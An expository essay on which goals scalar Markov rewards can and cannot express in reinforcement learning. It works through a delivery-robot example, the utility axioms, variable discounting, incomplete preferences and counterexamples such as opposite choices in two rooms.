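# What scalar rewards and preferences over trajectories cannot express: constraints, risk attitudes and hard limits in reinforcement learning

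## Rewards, trajectories and what it means to express a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent picks an action, its surroundings respond, and it receives a number called the reward. The aim of training is to find a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible over time. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and language models.

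In the standard set-up, the reward is also the designer's only way to specify the agent's goal. Some goals are easy to write as numbers, such as plus one for winning a game of chess and minus one for losing. Others are harder, such as keeping total damage below a set limit, never taking a certain kind of action, being extra cautious about rare disasters, or always being able to return to base. Whether a single number per step can express these goals is partly a mathematical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "express" means.

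### A delivery robot

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to the next, a starting point, a reward and a discount factor.

A robot carries a parcel from a depot to a customer. It has four states: at the depot, in the corridor, delivered and crashed. From the depot, it can take an icy ramp, take the corridor, or wait at the depot for one step. The ramp gets it to the customer in one step nine times out of ten and otherwise ends in a crash. The corridor is safe but takes two steps. Delivery and crash are final, and the robot receives no reward after either. The process is "Markov" because the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

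A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always take the ramp" or "toss a coin between the ramp and the corridor". A policy is deterministic if it never randomises, and stationary if its choice depends only on the current state and not on the past or the time step. One run of a policy produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions in that run. "Always take the ramp" has two possible trajectories here, a quick delivery with probability 0.9 and a crash with probability 0.1.

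A Markov reward attaches a number to the current state and action, or to the latest transition, and ignores everything earlier. Suppose the designer gives 10 for a delivery, −20 for a crash and 0 for anything else. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones shrunk by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, delivery by the ramp has a return of 10, a crash has a return of −20, and waiting forever has a return of 0. Delivery by the corridor comes one step later, so its return is 0.9 × 10 = 9. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run never ends, and it favours getting rewards sooner. At γ = 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. We can also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the run ends at the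 next step.

The ramp policy's return can vary, so we use its average, called the expected return and written J(π) for a policy π. The expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 for the ramp and 9 for the corridor. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return, so under this reward the robot should take the corridor.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected value of a "cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", a scalar being a single number. Researchers call this the reward hypothesis. It began as an informal statement rather than a theorem, and the lecture slides *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022) cite a web page and a 2017 lecture by Michael Littman for it. Reward in this sense differs from pleasure. In *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, a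 report on a 2023 discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, Taha gives the example of an athlete who endures pain in training to reach a later goal.

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton argued for a similar-sounding but different claim, that the abilities we associate with intelligence all serve to maximise reward. In their example, if a squirrel's brain works to maximise something like satiation, many separate abilities can come from pursuing that one quantity.

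The 2004 hypothesis is that some reward can capture any given goal, while the 2021 hypothesis is that pursuing a reward is enough to produce intelligence. Either could be true without the other. A squirrel could become very intelligent by pursuing a reward that poorly expresses anything a designer wants, and an agent whose reward perfectly expresses a goal might still not be intelligent enough to achieve it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) does connect the 2004 hypothesis to building AI, but the connection requires an extra premise, John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals.

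The two questions overlap in one place. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply by Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, singles out a claim by Silver and his co-authors that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and "risk-seeking or risk-averse utilities". Because this claim is about which goals a reward can represent, its truth depends on the answer to the 2004 question, whether or not the squirrel example holds.

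### Goals as preferences

Checking whether a reward captures a goal requires a description of the goal that isn't itself made of rewards. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat rewards as the syntax in which someone writes a goal down, and preferences as its meaning, because a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Doubling every reward in the robot's world also doubles each policy's expected return, which leaves the comparison between any two policies unchanged.

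A natural starting point is to define preferences over trajectories. The robot's designer might rank a quick delivery first, then a slow delivery, then an undelivered parcel, and finally a crash. Such preferences can express more than a Markov reward, because they can depend on order, repetition or anything else about the whole run.

However, the ranking alone does not determine what the robot should do, because taking the ramp gives it a 90 per cent chance of the best trajectory and a 10 per cent chance of the worst. Two designers could agree on the ranking of the four outcomes and still disagree about the ramp, because one of them minds crashes much more. They disagree about a lottery over trajectories, which is a probability distribution over them. Any policy yields such a lottery in a world with chance.

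Bowling and colleagues therefore define a goal as a preference between lotteries over finite histories, where a history is a trajectory of observations and actions. The definition does not mention the environment. The goal covers every lottery one could describe, and the environment limits which of them the agent can bring about. The definition also leaves open whose preference it is, so it applies both to agents that pursue their own preferences and to agents that pursue a designer's, as the robot does. Murphy says that whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means, and he points to preferences over trajectories as a way to make the phrase precise.

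### Three tests for expressing a goal

Suppose the designer wants the robot to use the corridor, and would rather it stay at the depot than risk the ramp. The table gives the expected returns of three simple policies under four rewards, all with γ = 0.9.

| Reward | Always corridor | Always wait | Always ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild: 10 for any delivery, −20 for a crash | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| Obedience: 0 for choosing the corridor, −1 for choosing anything else | 0 | −10 | −1 |
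| Severe: 10 for any delivery, −100 for a crash | 9 | 0 | −1 |
| Lopsided: 10 for delivery by the corridor, 1 for delivery by the ramp, −19 for a crash | 9 | 0 | −1 |

The weakest test requires only that the desired policy be optimal. All four rewards pass it, but passing shows little. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that every deterministic stationary policy, sensible or not, is optimal under some Markov reward. Their construction, which is also the one behind the obedience reward, gives 0 for the action the designer wants in each state and −1 for every other action. An agent that always takes the wanted action gets a return of 0, which is the maximum. This construction requires the designer to know the right action in every state beforehand, which is usually what training is meant to find out.

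Some goals fail even this test when they are not a single deterministic policy. Skalse and Abate give the example of "always go in the same direction", an instruction that several policies satisfy, one for each direction. If a Markov reward makes all of these policies optimal, then a policy that goes north in one place and east in another is also optimal, because any mixture of optimal actions is optimal.

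A stricter test is whether the reward ranks all policies correctly, from worst to best. The mild reward fails because, although it ranks the corridor first, as the designer wishes, it ranks the ramp (7) above waiting (0). The obedience reward fails in the same way, since the robot is penalized for a wrong choice once if it takes the ramp and repeatedly if it waits. Skalse and Abate prefer this test because training rarely finds the optimal policy in complex environments, so the reward needs to rank the imperfect policies that training does find correctly. If the robot never discovers the corridor door, the mild reward will lead it to take the ramp.

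The severe reward ranks the three policies correctly. But the test covers every policy, including those that randomise, so suppose the designer also agrees with the severe reward's ranking of all the other policies and of every lottery. The severe reward then fully expresses what this designer wants, and we can compare the lopsided reward with it.

The lopsided reward also passes the second test. Whenever the robot takes the ramp, it faces the same nine-to-one odds, and its average reward is −1 under both schemes (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 and 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 19). No policy can gain the chance of a quick delivery without the risk of a crash. So every policy, random or not, has the same expected return under the lopsided reward as under the severe one.

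Only the third test separates the two rewards. It requires the right order among all lotteries over trajectories, including those that no policy in the present environment can produce. The severe reward gives a certain quick delivery 10 and a certain slow delivery 9, while the lopsided reward gives them 1 and 9, so the two rewards rank these deliveries differently. The robot cannot currently be certain of a delivery by the ramp, but the disagreement matters if the environment changes. Suppose somebody spreads grit on the ice and the risk of a crash falls to one in two hundred. Under the severe reward the ramp is now worth 9.45 and beats the corridor, as the designer would want. Under the lopsided reward the ramp is worth 0.90, so the robot never switches from the corridor.

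The main theorem of Bowling and colleagues concerns this third standard. They show that a reward, together with a discount that may vary from one transition to the next, reproduces a preference over all lotteries exactly when the preference obeys five axioms. Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), used three accounts of a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories. In the first, as Abel and Ho describe it, a reward expresses the task when every acceptable policy has a strictly higher expected return than every unacceptable one, regardless of the order within each group. People disagree about which test a designer should care about, and many apparent contradictions about what rewards "can express" arise because authors are using different tests.

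### Occupancy measures

Much of what a Markov reward cannot do follows from one piece of arithmetic. For a given policy, count how often the agent takes each action in each state, on average over runs, with a visit at step t counting as γᵗ of a visit. The resulting list of numbers is the policy's occupancy measure, m(π). The expected return is then the reward of each state-action pair times its count, added up:

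J(π) = Σ R(s,a) · m(π)(s,a)

Here R(s,a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s. Skalse and Abate use this to split the evaluation of a policy into two stages. The first turns the policy into a list of counts, without using the rewards. The second adds up those counts, weighted by the rewards, so it is linear in the counts.

The robot acts in only two states, the depot and the corridor. Under the severe reward, leaving the depot for the corridor earns 0 and finishing the corridor earns 10. If the robot always takes the corridor, it chooses it at step 0, for a count of 1, and walks it at step 1, for a count of 0.9, so J = 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it always takes the ramp, the only count is 1 for the ramp, with an average reward of −1, so J = −1. If it tosses a fair coin to choose the route, the counts are 0.5 for choosing the ramp, 0.5 for choosing the corridor and 0.45 for walking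 it, each halfway between the counts of the two pure policies. The expected return is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.45 × 10 = 4, which is also halfway between −1 and 9.

J is linear in the counts but not in the policy's action probabilities. If the robot tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between waiting and leaving by the corridor, it soon leaves. Its count for choosing the corridor is 0.5 / (1 − 0.45), or about 0.91, its count for walking it is about 0.82, and J is about 8.2. To get 4.5, the midpoint between 0 for always waiting and 9 for leaving by the corridor at once, the robot has to toss once at the start and stick to the result.

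Mixing two policies' counts mixes their returns in the same proportions, so no Markov reward can make the mixture better than both policies. A Markov reward therefore cannot express a designer's preference for an even split between two routes over either route alone. Skalse and Abate give the example of rock, paper, scissors, where no Markov reward makes playing the three moves with equal probability the only optimal policy.

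Two policies with the same discounted counts have the same expected return under every Markov reward, even if their runs look nothing alike. For example, one robot tosses a fair coin at the start and either leaves at once by the corridor or waits at the depot forever. Another waits with probability 10/11 at each step and otherwise leaves by the corridor. Both have a count of 5 for waiting, 0.5 for choosing the corridor and 0.45 for walking it, so no Markov reward can rank one above the other at this discount factor. Yet the first robot delivers only half of its parcels on average, while the second delivers all of them, after an average of ten waits.

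## When preferences over trajectories reduce to a reward

A reward can agree with a designer about every lottery, as the severe reward does for the robot's designer, only if the designer's preferences are very orderly. Bowling and colleagues describe this order with five axioms. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used four of them in the 1940s to show when a person choosing among gambles acts as if maximising the average of some number. The fifth concerns time, and it allows a number for a whole run to be turned into a reward for each step.

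### Four axioms about lotteries

Let A, B and C be lotteries over trajectories. A ≿ B means the designer likes A at least as much as B. pA + (1 − p)B is the lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise.

Completeness requires A ≿ B or B ≿ A for every pair A and B. If both hold, the designer is indifferent, as between two identical corridors. The axiom rules out having no view at all. Because it covers lotteries, the designer must also be able to compare a guaranteed slow delivery with a quick one that has, for example, a 3 per cent risk of a crash.

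Transitivity means that if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. A designer who prefers a quick delivery to a slow one, and a slow one to none, must prefer a quick one to none. A simple voting rule can violate transitivity. Suppose the designer ranks three routes on speed, care and energy use, and prefers whichever of any two routes ranks higher on at least two of these criteria. Route 1 comes first on speed, second on care and third on energy. Route 2 comes second, third and first, and route 3 comes third, first and second. Then route 1 beats route 2, route 2 beats route 3, and route 3 beats route 1.

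Under independence, A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the designer would rather have a corridor delivery than leave the robot at the depot. A one-in-three chance that the customer cancels before the robot sets off applies equally to both plans, so it shouldn't change that preference. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend the axiom by imagining that someone has already tossed the coin that decides whether C happens, but hasn't revealed the result. If it came up C, the choice between A and B makes no difference, and if it didn't, the original preference applies. But independence met with scepticism early on, and several of the goals that rewards cannot express violate it.

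Continuity requires that if A ≿ B ≿ C, then some probability p makes pA + (1 − p)C exactly as good as B. Under the severe reward, a quick delivery is worth 10, a slow one 9 and a crash −100. Attempting a quick delivery with a 1 in 110 risk of a crash is then exactly as good as a slow delivery, since 10 × 109/110 − 100 × 1/110 = 9. If a designer thinks no crash risk is small enough to accept for a quicker delivery, no such p exists, and a single utility cannot represent the designer's preferences. By a theorem of Melvin Hausner's, the designer needs a list of utilities in order of priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this theorem to sequential decisions.

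By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, a preference satisfies all four axioms exactly when some utility function u assigns each trajectory a number such that the designer always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function u is unique up to multiplying by a positive constant and adding any constant.

The proof also gives a way to find the numbers. The best trajectory gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Every other trajectory gets the probability p at which the designer is indifferent between that trajectory and a gamble that yields the best with probability p and the worst otherwise. For the robot's four outcomes, a quick delivery gets 1, a slow one 109/110, an undelivered parcel 100/110 and a crash 0. Multiplying by 110 and subtracting 100 gives 10, 9, 0 and −100, the returns under the severe reward.

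### A reward with unlimited memory

A utility for whole runs is not yet a reward for single steps, but there is an easy way to get one. After each step, pay the agent the change in utility. If h is the history so far and t is the latest transition (one step of the run), write h·t for the history with t added at the end. The reward is then

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

When we add these rewards up over a run, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the complete run minus that of an empty one. So the four classical axioms are enough for some reward to exist, if it can depend on the entire past.

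Bowling and colleagues regard this version of the reward hypothesis as trivially true. The reward only divides the utility function into per-step amounts, and computing the reward at step 1,000 may require a complete record of the previous 999 steps. An agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

Assigning a separate value to every history is also a poor way to specify a goal. With five possible transitions at each step, there are nearly ten million ten-step histories, and the four axioms allow the designer to value each one without regard to the others. The agent then can't use the value of one history to infer the value of a similar one. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, says that learning would be impossible without stronger assumptions about the structure of preferences.

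### Temporal γ-indifference

To get a Markov reward, we need a rule that connects the value of a run to the value of its parts. Bowling and colleagues write t·A for a transition t followed by a lottery A. For any two lotteries A and B, they require the designer's preference for t·A over t·B to be γ(t) times as strong as the preference for A over B. The factor γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and can depend on t, but not on A or B.

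A preference relation gives only an order, so "γ(t) times as much" needs a translation. In terms of utilities, the requirement is

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

Moving the negative terms across gives

u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A)

If we divide both sides by 1 + γ(t), the weights on each side add up to 1, so each side is the expected utility of a lottery. The designer must be indifferent between those two lotteries:

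1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A

This is the axiom of temporal γ-indifference, where "~" means indifference. It no longer refers to utilities, so one could present it to a designer as a question about gambles.

The case γ(t) = 1 is the easiest to check, because all the weights are one half. Let t be a detour with reward −3, and suppose one history is worth 10 and another −20. If the detour comes before the good history, the lottery is worth ½ × (10 − 3) + ½ × (−20) = −6.5. If it comes before the bad one, the lottery is worth ½ × (−20 − 3) + ½ × 10 = −6.5. Either way, the robot has a 50 per cent chance of making the detour, and the designer doesn't care which history follows it.

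Now suppose the designer thinks a detour makes no difference when the run is going to end badly anyway. The bad history is then worth −20 with or without the detour. The first lottery is still worth −6.5, but the second is worth −5, so the axiom fails for γ(t) = 1. It holds for this pair with γ(t) = 0.9, because the detour shrinks the gap between the two histories from 30 to 27. But the same factor must fit every other pair too. A history worth 0 without the detour must then be worth −2 with it, and if the designer values it at −3 instead, no γ(t) works. If we plot each history's value with the detour against its value without it, the points must lie on a straight line with slope γ(t).

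The theorem follows quickly. Set the utility of the empty history to 0, use the empty history as B in the axiom, and call the utility of a single transition its reward, r(t). Then

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

A run of three transitions is therefore worth r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃), which is a discounted return whose discount can vary between transitions. Conversely, any preference that comes from such a reward and discount satisfies all five axioms. A revised version of the paper links to a formalisation in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

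The designer's preferences determine the discount γ(t) as well as the reward, so the discount is part of the goal, although engineers often treat it as a setting to adjust until training works. A constant γ(t) below 1 gives the usual discounted return, and γ(t) = 1 for every transition gives the undiscounted sum of rewards. A transition with γ(t) = 0 ends an episode, because later rewards don't count.

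Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers the reward r and the discount γ from a designer's comparisons. It uses the utility u of doing each transition once and of doing it twice in a row. Doing transition t once is worth r(t), and doing it twice is worth r(t) + γ(t)r(t), so γ(t) equals u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. If r(t) is zero, this formula divides by zero, and one would have to use a different continuation of t.

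### Why a fixed discount is too narrow

The reason for letting the discount vary comes from Pitis, whose example is an agent walking along a cliff forever. There are three parallel paths, and the agent can drop to the next one down but cannot climb back. The table shows the utilities he assigns to seven routes, and the returns under the reward that fits the first five when γ is fixed at 0.9.

| Route | Assigned utility | Return with γ = 0.9 |
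|---|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 |
| Start on middle, drop to low at once | 80 | 80 |
| Stay on middle one step, then drop to low | 70 | 70 |
| Start on high, drop to middle and then to low at once | 70 | 70 |
| Stay on high one step, then drop twice | 60 | 60 |
| High path forever | 50 | −30 |
| Middle path forever | 0 | −20 |

The assigned utilities seem reasonable, but any fixed discount γ below 1 puts the last two in the wrong order. Staying on the middle path for one step before dropping is worth 70, and dropping at once is worth 80, so the reward for staying must be 70 − 80γ. The same reasoning gives 60 − 70γ for staying on the high path. The middle path's reward is larger by 10 − 10γ, which is positive, so staying on the middle path forever must be worth more than staying on the high path forever.

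A variable discount removes the conflict. Pitis fits all seven utilities by giving a step along the high path a reward of 25 and a discount factor of 0.5, and a step along the middle path a reward of 0 and a discount factor of 0.875.

He also proves that for any fixed discount below 1, exactly one reward keeps the best policy optimal and gives it the right value. In the cliff example, this is the reward behind the right-hand column, and it correctly leads the agent to drop to the low path at once. But an agent that starts on the high path and never discovers the low one would get −30 for staying on the high path and −20 for dropping to the middle path and staying there. It would therefore drop, even though staying is worth 50 and dropping is worth −2 under the rewards and factors that fit all seven utilities.

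Pitis even allows factors above 1, as long as the distant future eventually carries almost no weight. Suppose each step on the high path multiplies later value by 1.2, but half the time the agent slips to the middle path, where the best continuation is worth 80. The value U of trying to stay on the high path satisfies U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80), so U is 182.5. A run that never slipped would have an infinite return, but such a run has probability zero.

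Bowling and colleagues cap the discount factor at 1. Their preferences also cover every finite sequence of observations and actions, including impossible ones. Pitis, by contrast, sees no sense in requiring a chess program to assign a value to a game in which the same opening move repeats forever. He defines preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy instead of finished trajectories, because a finished trajectory's risks have already been resolved. If the robot took the icy ramp and was lucky, it is unclear whether we should judge the choice or the result.

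### Memorylessness and additivity

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh returned to trajectories and found a simpler condition, which they call memorylessness. If the designer prefers one future to another, adding the same past to the start of both must not change that preference. A robot in the corridor can then choose what to do next without remembering how it got there. Under this condition, the designer can specify a reward and a positive multiplier for each transition instead of a separate number for every trajectory.

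Many people's preferences over money violate memorylessness. Someone may prefer 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow, yet prefer 110 dollars in 101 days to 100 dollars in 100 days. Adding a hundred-day wait before both options reverses the choice, which multiplying both options' values by the same positive number cannot do.

Memorylessness does not guarantee a plain sum of rewards, and it allows a journey made of the two better legs to be worth less than one made of the two worse legs. Suppose a smooth but slow first leg is worth 5 and multiplies the value of everything later by 0.1, while a rough but quick first leg is worth 4 and leaves later value unchanged. The second leg is worth 10 if it goes well and 8 if it goes less well. The smooth first leg followed by the better second leg is worth 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 6, while the rough first leg followed by the worse second leg is worth 4 + 8 = 12.

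A stronger condition, additivity, rules this out by making every multiplier 1, so the utility of a run is the total of its rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also describe a still stronger condition for goals in which only the start and end states matter. Chess and freestyle swimming have such goals, but gymnastics and figure skating don't, because the judges score the whole performance.

Temporal γ-indifference covers both of the weaker conditions. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the four classical axioms, additivity is the special case where γ(t) is always 1, and memorylessness corresponds to letting γ(t) be any non-negative number. The correspondence with memorylessness needs a small correction for transitions that end a run. If γ(t) is 0, the designer is indifferent between all futures after t, even if they prefer some of those futures to others without t. The original form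 of memorylessness forbids this, so Shakerinava and colleagues restate it with an exception for such transitions.

### When the designer sees more than the agent

So far the agent has been able to work out the reward from its own observations, but often it can't. The robot's sensors may register that it has handed over the parcel but not that the vase inside is broken, which the designer learns from the customer. Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to this case, which they call "objective goals". "Objective" here means that the goals belong to someone other than the agent, not that they are impartial or correct.

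The five axioms then apply to the designer's preferences over what the designer observes. The designer computes the reward, multiplies it by all the discounts so far and sends the result to the agent, which only has to add up what it receives. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent receives 10 for an intact delivery at the first step and 9 for one at the second.

This makes the theorem apply more widely, because a reward can now depend on facts the agent never sees. The designer's observations can include a small memory that tracks what has happened, so a reward can also express some goals that depend on the past. But more information doesn't help if the designer's preferences are circular, or if no level of risk would make a gamble exactly as good to the designer as a certain outcome.

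### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem establishes which preferences a Markov reward can express, but not whether a designer's preferences should have that form. The researchers who proved these results mostly don't try to answer that second question. Bowling and colleagues say that their account neither affirms nor refutes the reward hypothesis, and Pitis declines to argue for most of the classical axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate.

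Psychologists have found that people violate the classical axioms in many ways. These findings don't by themselves refute the reward hypothesis, because a person can state a coherent goal and still pursue it incoherently. They count against the hypothesis only if some goals still violate the axioms after people have thought carefully about them.

Extending preferences from histories to policies also requires choosing a rule. Bowling and colleagues say that a designer prefers one policy to another if, from some time onward, the designer always prefers the history the first policy has produced so far. Suppose one policy's total reward alternates forever between 0 and 1 while another's stays at ½. Neither policy stays ahead, so this rule does not rank them, even though the designer can compare any two histories. The theorem still holds, because the definition for rewards leaves the same policies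 unranked. Abel and Ho describe this way of comparing policies as one natural option among several, and they leave open which axioms goals should satisfy.

### Goods that resist comparison

Completeness is a demanding axiom if some things are incomparable. The philosopher Ruth Chang discusses virtues such as justice and mercy, and observes that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. Abel and colleagues add the example of a walk on the beach and a breakfast, and ask what common scale could measure both. In 1962 the game theorist Robert Aumann objected that completeness is too much to expect of a person's preferences, and he developed a utility theory without it.

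Completeness allows indifference, but calling two outcomes equal is a much stronger commitment than having no view about which is better. Suppose the designer of a hospital robot can't say whether it should spend an afternoon easing one patient's pain or protecting another's privacy. If the two afternoons were exactly equal in value, a single extra minute of pain relief would make easing the pain the better choice. Many people would still be as unsure as before. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and it seems to me decisive against treating every case of incomparability as a tie.

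Another reply is that a robot has to do something, so the designer should make a best guess at the missing preferences. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that one can usually complete an incomplete specification, though in more than one way. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a person who is forced to guess. The person has two utilities with no fixed exchange rate between them, and so weighs them slightly differently each time.

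For example, suppose option x scores 10 on the first utility and 2 on the second, while option y scores 4 and 7. The person picks x whenever the weight on the first utility is above 5/11 (about 0.45). If the weight varies around 0.5 and sometimes falls below this threshold, the person will sometimes pick x and sometimes y. Raising x's first score to 10.1 barely moves the threshold, so the person will still switch between them, whereas someone who had been indifferent would now always pick x.

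An observer who assumes a single utility will read these reversals as mistakes. In the model, a robot decides whether to act alone or defer to the person. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot never finds it best to defer if it is certain of the person's utility and treats the reversals as errors. If the person can answer "incomparable" and the robot keeps the two utilities separate, then acting alone is never clearly better than deferring to a rational person. However, the robot then often has no best option, and in the model it does nothing when that happens. This is acceptable for an assistant that can wait for instructions, but not for a robot already sliding down a ramp.

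Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that completeness fails for living things too. Evolution produces both grass and grasshoppers, and they hold that there is no fact about which is better. They conclude that survival is a standard to meet, not a quantity to maximise, and that no scalar reward can represent it. But a standard alone doesn't rule out a scalar reward, because "viable is better than not viable" is a complete ranking with two levels, and a reward could express it by being higher for viable organisms. Their argument also requires that viable organisms be incomparable rather than tied.

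The reason a preference is missing also matters. If the designer has not considered a pair of outcomes, the other axioms can often supply the missing preference. Under additivity, for instance, preferences over runs from one starting state determine all preferences over runs from the states reachable from it. But if the designer has considered the pair and still cannot rank it, the same calculation produces an exchange rate that the designer never held.

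### Which goals break which axiom

Some goals break more than one axiom. A limit on average cost, for example, can violate both independence and continuity.

| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A verdict, or indifference, for every pair of lotteries | Serve both justice and mercy, with no exchange rate between them |
| Transitivity | No circular preferences | Choose whichever of two routes wins on most of three criteria |
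| Independence | The same preference after mixing both options with the same third lottery | Gather food while keeping average risk within a survival budget, an example from Hamidi and Deacon |
| Continuity | A break-even gamble between better and worse outcomes | Never accept any added chance of a catastrophe, whatever the benefit |
| Temporal γ-indifference | One factor per transition that rescales all later differences in value | Take a different action in the second room from the one taken in the first |

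## Goals that depend on the past or on behaviour elsewhere

A Markov reward can depend only on the latest step, but many ordinary instructions depend on what happened earlier or on what the agent does elsewhere. Whether a robot should hand over a parcel may depend on whether it rang the bell first, and whether it should turn left may depend on which way it turns in another room. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* contains the standard examples of such tasks and a procedure for deciding whether any Markov reward can express a given task in a given environment.

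### Three ways to describe a task

In the paper's thought experiment, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind and writes a reward meant to get an agent, Bob, to do it. She can describe the task as a list of acceptable deterministic policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. A ranking needn't compare every pair. For example, a ranking of trajectories might put those that reach the goal safely within thirty steps above those that don't.

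A reward function meets the loose standard for a list of acceptable policies if each of them earns a higher return than every unacceptable one. The strict standard also requires the acceptable policies to earn equal returns. Suppose there are two states with two actions each, and the only unacceptable policy takes the second action in both. A reward of 1 for the first action and 0 for the second meets the loose standard. No reward function meets the strict one, because if switching to the second action in either state alone leaves the return unchanged, switching in both does too.

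The main theorem is that all three kinds of description include tasks that no Markov reward can express.

### Opposite choices in two rooms

Suppose a robot passes through two rooms. Each has a left and a right exit, and both exits lead onward. The designer wants the robot to use opposite sides in the two rooms, so left-right and right-left are acceptable, while left-left and right-right are not. Let a(L) and a(R) be the rewards for the exits in the first room, and b(L) and b(R) those in the second. The four returns are

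- left-right: a(L) + γb(R)
- left-left: a(L) + γb(L)
- right-left: a(R) + γb(L)
- right-right: a(R) + γb(R)

Left-right beats left-left only if b(R) is greater than b(L), and right-left beats right-right only if b(L) is greater than b(R). These conditions contradict each other, so no Markov reward expresses the task. Changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities doesn't remove the contradiction. Neither does ranking trajectories instead of policies, because it leads to the same two inequalities.

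Bowling and colleagues call this an "entailment" failure, since the value of one policy forces a conclusion about another. They trace it to temporal γ-indifference, the axiom that gives each transition one factor for rescaling all later differences in value. After a left exit, the designer prefers going right in the second room, and after a right exit, going left. The axiom rules this out because a factor between 0 and 1 can shrink a difference in value but can't reverse it.

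Nothing about the task is confused. A nurse who gives two injections in opposite arms has a goal of exactly this form.

### Behaviour in places the agent never reaches

The paper's other counterexample concerns a state that the agent never visits. Imagine a guard robot that should always stay in the hall, and should whisper rather than shout if it is ever in the library. Compare a robot that stays in the hall and would whisper in the library with one that stays in the hall and would shout. If each step in the hall earns r, both have the return

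r + γr + γ²r + … = r / (1 − γ)

The designer wants the whisperer to score strictly higher, but the two returns are equal whatever r is.

Bowling and colleagues call this the "steady state" type and don't count it as a failure of reward. They assume that a preference between policies must come from a preference between the histories the policies produce. These two robots produce identical histories, so a designer who ranks one above the other violates that assumption rather than any of the five axioms.

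This answer is convincing for goals about what actually happens. The designer may still have a good reason to care about the library, since somebody could push the robot into it. A penalty for shouting covers that case, because it correctly ranks histories that take place there. Judging policies by their average return over several possible starting states, including the library, would also make the whispering task expressible, though the two-room task still could not be expressed. But a penalty doesn't ensure that the robot learns to whisper, because a robot that never enters the library during training never receives it.

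### Deciding whether a reward exists

The paper's procedure treats the rewards as unknowns. Given the transition probabilities, one can compute each policy's occupancy measure m(π). Because the expected return is linear in the rewards, "policy A must beat policy B by at least ε" becomes a linear inequality:

R · m(A) ≥ R · m(B) + ε

Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under such inequalities, then finds the rewards that make the margin ε as large as possible. If that margin is positive, the rewards express the task; otherwise, no Markov reward does. In the two rooms, the inequalities require γ[b(R) − b(L)] ≥ ε and γ[b(L) − b(R)] ≥ ε. Adding them gives 0 ≥ 2ε, so ε cannot be positive.

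Comparing every pair of policies would take too long, since an environment with ten states and four actions has 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, or about a million. The procedure therefore compares acceptable policies only with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Each acceptable policy has at most 30 of these in this example. These comparisons are enough because any unacceptable policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal. It must become a neighbour before it becomes acceptable, so the original policy is no better than that neighbour, which is worse than every acceptable policy.

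The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and the task description, provided rewards can take any value. The problem becomes NP-hard if rewards must come from a finite set, such as 0 and 1.

The procedure can also search for one reward that works in several environments. Sometimes no such reward exists, even though each environment has a suitable reward of its own. Suppose the designer wants a robot to take action 1 in room A and action 2 in room B. In one building, action 1 means "stay" and action 2 means "switch rooms", so the robot should settle in room A. In another building the meanings are swapped, so it should settle in room B. A reward that depends only on the room can't favour room A in one building and room B in the other. A designer who doesn't know which building the robot will enter may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward.

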